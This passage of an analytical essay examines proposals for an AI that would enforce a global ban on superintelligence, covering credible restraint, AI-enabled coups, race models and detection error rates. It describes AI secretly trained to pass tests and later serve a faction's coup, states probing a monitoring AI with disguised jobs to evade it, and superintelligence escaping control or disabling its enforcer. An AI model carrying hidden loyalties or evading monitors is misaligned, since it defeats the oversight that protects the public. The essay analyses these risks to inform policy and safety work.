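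This history gives some reason to hope that people with a frightening advantage won't use it to conquer their rivals, but much less reason to hope that they will give it up. The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs only on terms that the Soviet Union saw as disguised American control. When the Soviet Union refused, the United States kept its bombs and built more. The American monopoly ended because the Soviet Union caught up, and the purpose of a blocking AI is to prevent that.

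The analogy is weak in other ways too. Atomic bombs couldn't search the world for secret laboratories, and a reluctance to kill like Truman's would do little to restrain covert sabotage. Truman also had to answer to Congress and the voters, whereas a company with a blocking AI might answer to neither. A blocking AI might also let a small group dominate the world. KatjaGrace pointed out that no small group could easily have done so in the 1940s, and that the United States, even if it could have, was already a large part of the world.

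### Why a promise made in advance is hard to believe

Operators could promise, before the AI was finished, not to abuse it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise its adversaries that it wouldn't use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. An adversary that expected to be at America's mercy might start a war to prevent that, so a promise it believed would also protect the United States.

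Keeping that promise requires less than handing over power, because a government could leave every other country in peace for centuries without giving up its advantage. Even so, the promise is hard to make believable, for two reasons that Patell and Guest call the power shift and type shift problems.

The power shift problem is that AI could change what a government can gain or afford. A trillion-dollar fine would matter a great deal to the United States today, but might seem trivial after AI had made the country many times richer. A government's good behaviour while other countries can punish it is also poor evidence of how it would behave once they can't.

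The type shift problem is that the government's wishes may change too. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may come to want things they had never thought possible. An adversary might accept that the current president is sincere and still worry about the next one, or about the same president five years later.

Governments usually try to make promises believable through costly signals, which are actions a state would be unlikely to take if it were bluffing. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost. To compare them, suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals, and the signal costs 120. The numbers are invented, but the logic follows Patell and Guest's model.

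| Kind of cost | Result of keeping the promise | Result of breaking it | An aggressive government would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: it loses its reputation if it breaks the promise | 0 | −20 | Keep it |
| Sunk: it spends the money now | −120 | −20 | Break it |
| Installment: it will have to spend the money later | −120 | −20 | Break it |
| Reducible: it pays a deposit and gets it back if it keeps the promise | 0 | −20 | Keep it |

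Sunk and installment costs don't change which choice is better for the government, because it bears them whatever it does. They also don't reveal its intentions. An aggressive government expects to win so much by waiting that it wants to avoid an early war at least as much as a peaceful one does, so it will accept these costs just as readily to look harmless.

Tying hands and deposits can work, but only if the government would lose at least as much as it gained by breaking its promise. If it lost 30 in the example, it would still end up 70 better off. Harm to its reputation is unlikely to be a large enough loss. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer have any way to punish the United States. They think there would still be some loss, because leaders may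 prefer leading an admired country to leading a tyranny. But a rival would be unwise to stake its survival on that preference.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to trample the adversary. Suppose the adversary gives the first a 50% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if the first two are true. It then expects a 12.5% chance of being trampled. If American reassurances halve only the third probability, the overall chance falls to 6.25%, which might be low enough to prevent a war. But if the adversary is certain that the first two are true, it still expects a 25% chance of being trampled after the same reassurances. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible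 in that case, though perhaps not impossible, and more feasible under realistic uncertainty.

A blocking AI makes the hard case more likely. Its builders would have to convince other countries that it could stop any project anywhere, or people would keep testing it. The more convincing they were, the less anyone would doubt their power. Patell and Guest also point out that a promise may need to last only until rivals catch up. A ban that worked would prevent rivals from catching up through superintelligence, so the promise would have to last at least as long as the ban.

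### Removing the choice

Operators who can't make a promise believable could try to make it impossible to break. Patell and Guest call such measures "foreclosure guarantees". A country might build AI that can't do what dominating others would require, such as designing devastating new weapons, or AI that could do these things but refuses to, even when its operators ask.

Neither kind of guarantee is easy to provide. Users have often found ways around the limits that developers set, and a government with full access to its own AI could retrain it. Other countries would have to check that every AI they knew about had the limits and that no secret AI lacked them. Even a harmless AI might help invent technologies that people could turn into weapons without its help, or help build a successor with no limits. Patell and Guest consider making each AI refuse to help build any successor that lacked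 the guarantee, but they warn that this would be extremely difficult and could lock in badly chosen principles.

A blocking AI raises a problem that Patell and Guest don't have to solve, because it may need to sabotage a data centre in a country that has attacked nobody. They want to rule out attacks on such countries. The blocker's operators would have to preserve its ability to attack AI projects while removing its ability to attack anything else. A guarantee based on abilities probably can't do this, because the same hacking skills work on both, so the AI would have to judge each target and refuse to attack any that isn't an AI project.

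The same conflict affects "active shields", one of three more speculative mechanisms that Patell and Guest discuss. K. Eric Drexler proposed these weapons, which would have built-in limits on offensive use, in 1987. If they could fire only in response to aggression, nobody could use them for a first strike, but they also couldn't stop a laboratory from quietly building superintelligence unless that counted as aggression. If it did, operators would be tempted to fake evidence that a target was building it. Geographical limits are easier to check, because a weapon only has to detect its own location, but a worldwide ban leaves few places where the weapons could be barred from firing.

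Escrow looks more promising. A country would leave something valuable with a third party and lose it by breaking its word. Money returned on a fixed date wouldn't help much, since the country could wait for the refund and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips abroad indefinitely, where the country could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. For a blocking AI, this could mean running much of the system on chips spread across several countries, so that the operators would lose part of their power if they kept it too long. This would work only while the hosts could seize or destroy the chips before the operators stopped them. The hosts would also need to resist blackmail by anyone who wanted the ban to fail.

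The third mechanism would automatically disable some of the country's own assets, such as the power supply of its military data centres, if the country launched a first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint about serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. In both cases, the punishment follows unless somebody acts to stop it. Designers could apply the same principle to the handover by making the AI's authority expire unless several independent bodies voted to renew it. Operators would then need agreement to keep their power, rather than to give it up, as they would under many arrangements. However, a single body could end the ban by withholding its vote while superintelligence was still dangerous.

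Patell and Guest admit that these three mechanisms are far outside normal national security policy, and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. Their more ordinary suggestions, such as giving Congress more authority over the use of force, are easier to imagine but might not cover a blocking AI. One bill from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict partly by whether members of the armed forces took part for more than a week, but an AI could wreck a foreign data centre in an afternoon without involving any soldiers. If the government kept its role secret, the rules on covert action would apply, which in some circumstances allow a president to keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

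### Turning the AI against its own institutions

So far "the operators" has meant a government or company acting as a unit, but a few people inside it might take control of the AI for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways AI could remove the need for willing accomplices.

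The most direct route is for a head of state or military commander to replace people with AI that is loyal to the leader personally. This could work even if the AI had no ambition of its own. If AI runs the surveillance, guards the buildings and flies the drones, the leader no longer has to give illegal orders to people who might object.

A subtler danger is that the leaders of an AI project could make the system secretly loyal to them, training it to behave normally in every test and then serve them when it mattered. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security checks and later carry out a coup. A secret loyalty might be harder to find than the hidden override Goertzel worried about in his AI Nanny, because it could be spread throughout the AI's training, with no password to discover. An AI that helps train its successors might also pass the loyalty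 on to them.

The third way is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might be the only people able to use AI far better than humans at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. They could use it to gather power gradually until nobody could stop them. A ban on superintelligence makes exclusive access more likely, because it gives officials a respectable reason to keep the most capable AI away from everyone else.

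Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers write and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable AI with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. An AI that followed such rules would obey an institution and its laws rather than whoever gives it orders, so it would refuse to help with a coup even if the president ordered it. It would need some way to tell when its superiors had stopped obeying the institution and its laws.

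Sharing is the hardest of these safeguards to combine with a ban. If courts, legislators and outside auditors have AI comparable to the blocker, they can check what the operators are doing, but someone could also steal such an AI from more places. A compromise would be to let several bodies use the same AI and see a record of every order, without giving any of them a copy. That would make access less exclusive. It wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty, because the record would look normal until the coup began, so someone would also have to investigate how the AI was trained.

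These safeguards also have to be in place early. People could test for secret loyalties before the AI controlled anything important, and withdraw if they found any. After the AI had taken over much of the police and armed forces, the same discovery might come too late to help.

### Pressure to end the ban too soon

Operators could also lift the ban too soon. Stopping every rival project should in theory give them as long as they need to work out what kind of superintelligence to build, but Cederborg (2024) argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that competition among them could take that time away.

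In Cederborg's main scenario, a group of people with enhanced intelligence build a limited AI that runs their minds as software and permanently removes all pressure from competing projects. They can launch a superintelligence by majority vote, or vote to exclude any member whose enhancement has gone wrong. They test each new enhancement on only a quarter of the group. The most recently enhanced members then realise that the procedure has changed their values. They could be excluded if the others find out, so they have a reason to push for a launch before that happens.

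They might succeed, because they are the most capable people in the group and probably among the most persuasive. They could argue truthfully that waiting is dangerous, since the next enhancement might produce a powerful mind with hidden and alien values. The group already has a popular plan for a superintelligence. The plan has no known serious flaws, but nobody has studied it thoroughly, because they all expected to have plenty of time.

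Cederborg worries that people can be good at building an AI that pursues a chosen goal and still be bad at seeing what is wrong with the goal. His example is a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In this version, something like a parliament would settle disagreements. It had been a fairly prominent proposal for years before anyone noticed that it would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake.

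The scenario depends on many unusual assumptions, and Cederborg acknowledges that each added detail makes it less likely. He uses it as a counterexample to the belief that removing outside competition must leave enough time. The same post has a simpler, more convincing scenario in which a large population of ordinary people controls the blocking AI, and launching a superintelligence takes a two-thirds majority. One side has enough votes today, but the other is growing.

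Suppose the larger side has 70% support and loses one percentage point a year. After three years it will have 67%, which is just enough, but after four it will fall short with 66%. Even without a foreign rival, it has about three years to act before it loses its chance to choose the values that will shape the future. It may decide that an imperfect superintelligence now is better than one its opponents have influenced. A president nearing the end of a final term or a coalition about to lose an election could feel the same pressure.

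A higher threshold would prevent some rushed launches, but whichever side was about to fall below it would still have a reason to hurry. The founders could instead forbid any launch before a fixed date, and build the blocking AI so that no vote could bring the date forward. This would remove the reason to rush until the date was near. But, as with Goertzel's 200-year rule, people who solved the problem early would still have to wait. They might think the wait reasonable if the alternative was to let a temporary majority make a permanent choice.

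## Why might people build one despite the warnings?

The people best placed to build a blocking AI know these dangers well, but they might still go ahead if they thought not building it would be worse. No company or government has announced such a project, so most of the evidence about motives comes from people who built or called for advanced AI for other purposes.

### What AI developers have said about their motives

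OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, grew out of a belief that AI was coming whatever anyone did. In May 2015, before the company existed, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed using the technology "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious how to do that, "the 5 of us would decide", meaning Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Their messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

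Altman worried about who would develop advanced AI first, and he trusted his own group's intentions. He wanted AI to empower individuals rather than let him rule them, and he thought spreading it widely was the safest course. But his plan still left the hard cases to five unelected people. Musk feared competitors more than Altman did. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was describing a rival, and his description is not evidence of what DeepMind's founders wanted.

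By 2017 OpenAI's founders had begun to fear each other. They had decided they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and Musk wanted initial control of it. He wrote that this would change quickly, and that he would be comfortable with a quarter of the influence on an eventual board of 16. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, answered that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and said it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they worried that he would keep control anyway as the company got closer to building it. Musk called off the negotiations nine minutes after they sent their reply.

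Patell and Guest describe hostile governments that have the same worry about changing intentions, but here the worry arose between colleagues who had worked together for almost two years.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control because their shares seemed good enough. They asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and how AGI connected to his political goals. They evidently suspected him of ambition, though their suspicion doesn't establish that he had any.

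OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others while Musk was suing the company, so it had an incentive to select those that helped its case. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same passage about absolute control. Altman testified at the trial in May 2026 that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The verdict didn't settle whose account of the founders' motives was right, because the jury found only that Musk had waited too long to sue, as Taha (2026) reports in *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*.

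The emails also show a fear of extinction. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same message he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and an increase in staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He seems to have concluded that careful people should lead the race, rather than that everyone should stop.

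Others have reached a conclusion much closer to a blocking AI. Critch wrote in 2022 that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that an AGI company should forcibly shut down all the others. They thought this was the only morally right thing to do, and that the other companies wouldn't shut down unless forced. They are the clearest examples of people who want a blocking AI because they are afraid of extinction. Critch added that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share their view.

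### A lead for the democracies

National security is a motive that more people in government share. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, and that the United States has to build it before China does. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

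He considered a safety treaty fanciful, because a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also understand how much it could gain by breaking it. He hoped instead for a large lead, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to work on safety and still be ahead, which a country two months ahead could not do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related case the same year in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, quotes both phrases. It also reports that a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

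A country can seek a lead in a technology without planning to stop others by force, and leading countries usually leave others free to develop it. Amodei's call for military superiority doesn't commit him to shutting down anybody's AI projects. Aschenbrenner comes closer to such a commitment, because he wants the United States to "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted limits on the spread of superintelligence. He expects them to agree because they would have no other option. If the United States then used its own AI to enforce those limits, it would be operating a blocking AI, even if it had set out only to win a race.

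Aschenbrenner acknowledges the "terrible temptation" to use the power of superintelligence to crush dissent and lock in a grand plan for humanity, but hopes that the American constitutional tradition will prevent this. Katzke and Futerman are less hopeful. They argue that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over China, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

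Critics object to the idea of a democratic coalition, which Amodei calls an "entente", for quite different reasons. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethics. A critic in Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and sees the American military itself as a danger.

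### The unilateralist's curse

A blocking AI could be a mistake even if everybody able to build one had good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of actors who all want only the common good, any of whom could take a step that affects all the others. If each follows its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because only one of them has to decide in favour.

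Suppose that ten companies or governments could each build a blocking AI, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 10% chance of going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. Even if the other nine correctly decide not to build one, they would still be exposed to a system they can't stop.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

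| Assumption changed | Chance that someone goes ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Only three actors are able to build it | 27% |
| Half the time, all ten follow one shared judgement | 38% |
| All ten always follow one shared judgement | 10% |
| Fear of retaliation cuts each actor's chance to 2% | 18% |
| Fear of each other raises each actor's chance to 20% | 89% |
| Nobody can go ahead unless at least two are in favour | 26% |
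| Nobody can go ahead unless at least six are in favour | 0.015% |

In practice, judgements are partly correlated, because the people making them read the same research and often know each other. This makes it less likely that anyone goes ahead. But if all ten actors rely on the same judgement and it is wrong, they all go ahead and race each other. On average, one actor in ten goes ahead whether the judgements are independent or shared.

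Deterrence could raise or lower the figure. If the major powers would sabotage any bid for monopoly, as in the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, fewer actors should dare to try. But each of them may fear that another will try first and succeed. Altman's 2015 email, for example, shows him deciding to build because he expected others to.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, the "winner's curse". The winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A government about to launch a blocking AI should likewise worry if every other capable government has rejected it, because the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risks or most trusts itself with power.

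Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which would make actors more reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit history doesn't clearly support it. Also, if only a blocking AI could save humanity, ten independent chances that somebody would build one would be a valuable safeguard. Even so, the case for conformity is stronger here than for most inventions. People can usually correct a bad invention later, but the first blocking AI might prevent them from building anything able to overrule it.

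### What the race models predict

Competition may give developers a reason to accept dangers they fully understand. Researchers have used simple mathematical models to show which beliefs make racing look sensible, though these models can't predict what any government will do.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

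A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, μ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. It chooses a level equal to the lead divided by e, again up to 1. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

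| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0% | 22% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger. So does more information about rivals' progress, because a leader who knows that somebody is close behind has a reason to cut corners that an uninformed leader lacks. This counts against the hope that governments will keep each other in check by watching each other's projects.

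Enmity in this model also depends on how bad a team thinks a disaster would be. Suppose a team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −C. On the model's scale, its enmity e is 1 ÷ (1 + C). A team that thinks a disaster is no worse than losing has an enmity of 1, while a team that thinks a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good has an enmity of 0.1. So warnings could work even between bitter rivals, if they convince each side that losing control is much worse than losing the race.

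*The Manhattan Trap* considers whether the United States and China would each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumption behind racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that it makes racing reckless. A rival facing permanent inferiority might attack. An AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and progress sudden enough to create such a lead would leave little time to make the AI safe.

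A government could take the warnings seriously and build a superintelligence anyway. Suppose the United States believes there is a 10% chance that its superintelligence would escape control and destroy humanity. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate everybody. If the United States considers extinction and domination equally bad, it will build its own, because 10% is the lower risk.

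But this treats China's behaviour as fixed. Katzke and Futerman think that both states would rather hold back together, which makes the situation a "trust dilemma". Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses these last two numbers, which would contradict their argument.) Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back, p, satisfies

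10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means p > 1/9, or about 11%. Even fairly poor inspections could provide that much confidence.

How confident a state must be in its rival depends mostly on the payoffs, however. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. Someone who expects to control the AI and win an "eternal 1991" may well believe that racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. The disagreement is mostly about how likely the winner is to keep control of the AI.

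*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate where one situation turns into the other. Two states again choose between racing and pausing, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state gets 1 for winning safely, −C if either state loses control, and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. W is the size of the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. Racing also makes a state faster. In the main version of the model, a state that races while an equally matched rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

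For two equally capable states, the formulas give two thresholds for C, the perceived cost of losing control:

| Version of the model | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the technology | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, little uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

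In the first version, both states race if they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma, where each would pause if it expected the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as a geopolitical victory is good, so a government that really believed there was a 15% risk of extinction should pause, even alone. In the model, governments race because they doubt the danger or because they expect to keep control.

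An unequal race can have a different result. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both did the same thing. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, this state prefers to pause, but its weaker rival prefers to race. The leader's pause raises the rival's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader has a reason to want a blocking AI, because it would like to stop but can't rely on its rival to do the same.

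Roussel and colleagues believe C is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which collected more than 30,000 signatures, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year, and polls of the American public. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They acknowledge that competition still dominates geopolitics, and that the model leaves out elections, additional countries and changes over time.

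The "pause" in their model is also milder than a ban. If both states pause, they still go on to build superintelligence, but safely, and each has a chance of winning. A permanent ban would deny both that chance. The thresholds therefore provide little evidence about whether governments would accept a blocker like Tegmark's Gatekeeper, and more about whether they would agree to go slowly.

### Does planning to stop rivals make the race worse?

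Critch objects to forcible shutdowns mainly because planning one would do harm before anyone attempted it. An AGI company that planned to shut down all the others would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and outsiders would stop cooperating with it. As the company grew and staff came and went, its members would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could interfere, perhaps before anyone knew whether it was safe.

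Former employees would talk, and rival companies would learn that somebody intended to destroy their hardware. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and try harder to finish first. As a rough guide, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if news of such a plan raised the enmity between two teams with public capabilities from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 42% to 67%.

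Critch thinks humanity should have ways to shut down dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, without explosives or mass manipulation. But he objects to AGI companies preparing to do this themselves. He wants them to show neutral, influential outsiders what their systems can do so that legitimate authorities can act.

A commenter answered with the example of gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world hasn't banned it, even though regulators have plenty of ideas for controlling it, its dangers are much easier to understand than those of AI, and it has no enormous industry behind it. The commenter therefore doubted that governments would do better with AI. Yudkowsky was sharper, telling Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler. The comparison is a strong reply to Critch's hopes for regulation,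 but it doesn't answer his warning about hostility. About a year later, the first commenter conceded that the world had moved marginally closer to stopping work on more capable AI, but still didn't expect a ban.

The same commenter said that Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning to act alone without comparing them with the alternative. If one determined company is far more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together, the plan could still reduce the risk of extinction despite the hostility it creates. Critch replied that nobody can assess the act separately from the years of preparation. That is fair, but it doesn't make the missing comparison, and neither side offered numbers.

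Others doubted the plan would affect the race much, because companies already have overwhelming reasons to hurry. The race model allows for this too, since a threat to shut down the losers can't raise enmity that is already at its maximum of 1. Critch's warning therefore matters most while developers still trust each other somewhat.

One commenter proposed, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company in order to shut down the others, but that a good person who happened to have an AI able to do it should use it. The commenter argued that bad people would seize such an opportunity anyway, so a norm against it would restrain only good people. But almost everybody in the OpenAI emails considered themselves good, and they still didn't trust each other with control. A norm that lets anyone with good intentions go ahead also recreates the unilateralist's curse.

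### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic is a useful test of how warnings affect AI development in practice, because its leaders issue so many. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. He also called the coming transition inevitable, much as Altman had in 2015. Anthropic has had to decide whether to stop while others continue, although neither it nor its critics describe its products as a blocking AI.

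From 2023 the company's policy was to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It said that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is how a player reasons in what Roussel and colleagues call a trust dilemma, where it makes sense to pause only if the others do. The reason is serious, but any company in a race can give it, and it could justify carrying on at almost any level of danger.

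## How accurately could an AI enforce a ban?

A blocking AI can miss a forbidden project or stop a harmless one, even if it means well, has no interest in keeping its power and serves honest operators. How often it makes these mistakes depends partly on its skill and partly on how rare forbidden projects are, which it doesn't control.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the world runs a million large computing jobs a year, and ten of them are forbidden attempts to train something close to a superintelligence. The blocking AI correctly flags 99% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A blocker has to detect projects, judge them, stop them and keep doing all three. This example covers only judging, so it assumes that the AI already knows about every job.

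Suppose an AI checks a million computing jobs a year, ten of which break the ban, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Even if it caught all ten violations, it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. It would be right about 99.9% of all jobs, but about 99% of its alarms would be false. Doctors have the same problem when they screen people without symptoms for a rare disease.

The chance of catching all ten forbidden jobs in a year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of missing at least one. Over ten years there are a hundred forbidden jobs, and the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Over thirty years it is 95%.

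| Input changed | False alarms a year | Chance of a miss within a year | Chance of a miss within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| The AI detects 95% of forbidden jobs | 1,000 | 40% | 99% |
| The AI detects 99.9% of forbidden jobs | 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| It detects 99.9%, but with false alarms over 1% of harmless jobs | 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| There is only one forbidden job a year | 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
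| There are 100 million jobs, ten of them forbidden | 100,000 | 10% | 63% |

The fourth row shows the usual trade-off. An AI that treats more jobs as suspicious catches more forbidden ones but also stops more harmless ones. The last row shows roughly what happens if better algorithms force the AI to watch smaller and smaller computers.

A thousand false alarms a year, or about three a day, may be tolerable if each one leads only to a visit from inspectors, which most people would never notice. But if the AI automatically sabotaged every job it flagged, it would attack about a hundred harmless projects for each forbidden one, and some of those harmless projects would belong to nuclear-armed states.

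Inspectors also make mistakes. If they recognise 99% of the forbidden jobs that the AI sends them, the two checks together catch only 98%, and the ten-year chance of a miss rises from 63% to 87%. Operators could instead run two AIs and investigate whenever either raised an alarm. If the AIs' mistakes were independent, they would together detect 99.99% of forbidden jobs, and the ten-year chance of a miss would fall to 1%, but they would also raise about 2,000 false alarms a year. Two AIs trained on similar data would probably miss many of the same jobs, though, and if they missed exactly the same ones, adding the second would not improve detection.

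### Why one miss may be enough

Most law enforcement works even if it misses a few violations. A tax office that fails to notice 1% of fraud still collects most of the tax. But if the people who fear superintelligence are right, a single miss could end a ban on it permanently, because the first superintelligence might disable the AI enforcing the ban.

Not every missed job would produce a superintelligence. If one in ten did, the chance of a disaster would be about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. A project might also need several large jobs, each of which gives the AI another chance to detect it. But a disguise that works on the first job will probably work on the rest, so the chance that five jobs would all escape notice is far higher than the one in ten billion it would be if each had an independent 1% chance.

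A state could also test disguises by submitting a series of harmless jobs, each made to look a little different, and seeing which ones the AI questioned. If each disguise had a 1% chance of getting through, a state that tried a hundred would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked, and could then reuse it for every forbidden job. If such testing brought the AI's detection rate down to 50%, the AI would almost certainly miss at least one of the ten forbidden jobs in the first year.

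The operators might not notice the decline, because they would know about the forbidden jobs the AI caught but not the ones it missed. They could measure its accuracy by hiding decoys among the real jobs. For them to be 95% confident that it catches at least 99.99% of such decoys, it would have to catch about 30,000 in a row. Even then, they would have tested it only on tricks they had thought of.

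### What exactly is forbidden?

In the example, every job is clearly either forbidden or harmless. In practice, somebody has to draw that line, and the definitions of superintelligence are little help because nobody can check a project against them until the AI exists. A blocker therefore has to forbid steps towards superintelligence, nearly all of which also serve other purposes. A faster chip, for instance, can train a dangerous model or a model that reads X-rays.

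The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes this approach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Critics, including a writer for Reason magazine that November, object that it would ban AI that people already use.

Supporters might answer that some existing AI is dangerous enough to forbid, but the objection raises a problem that better drafting may not solve. If the law defines forbidden AI by a trait that appears early enough to serve as a warning, a lot of useful AI will probably have that trait too. If it uses a trait found only in dangerous systems, there will be hardly any warning. Wherever legislators draw the line between these, an AI enforcing their law will stop harmless work, act late, or both.

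Borderline cases may also outnumber false alarms. If reasonable people would disagree about 1% of the million jobs, there would be 10,000 disputed cases a year, ten times the number of false alarms in the example. Better detection wouldn't settle them, because the AI could know everything about a job and still have to decide what the rule meant. An AI might apply its interpretation consistently, which human officials often fail to do, but a bad interpretation would then affect every case it applied to.

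### The limits on Claude Fable 5

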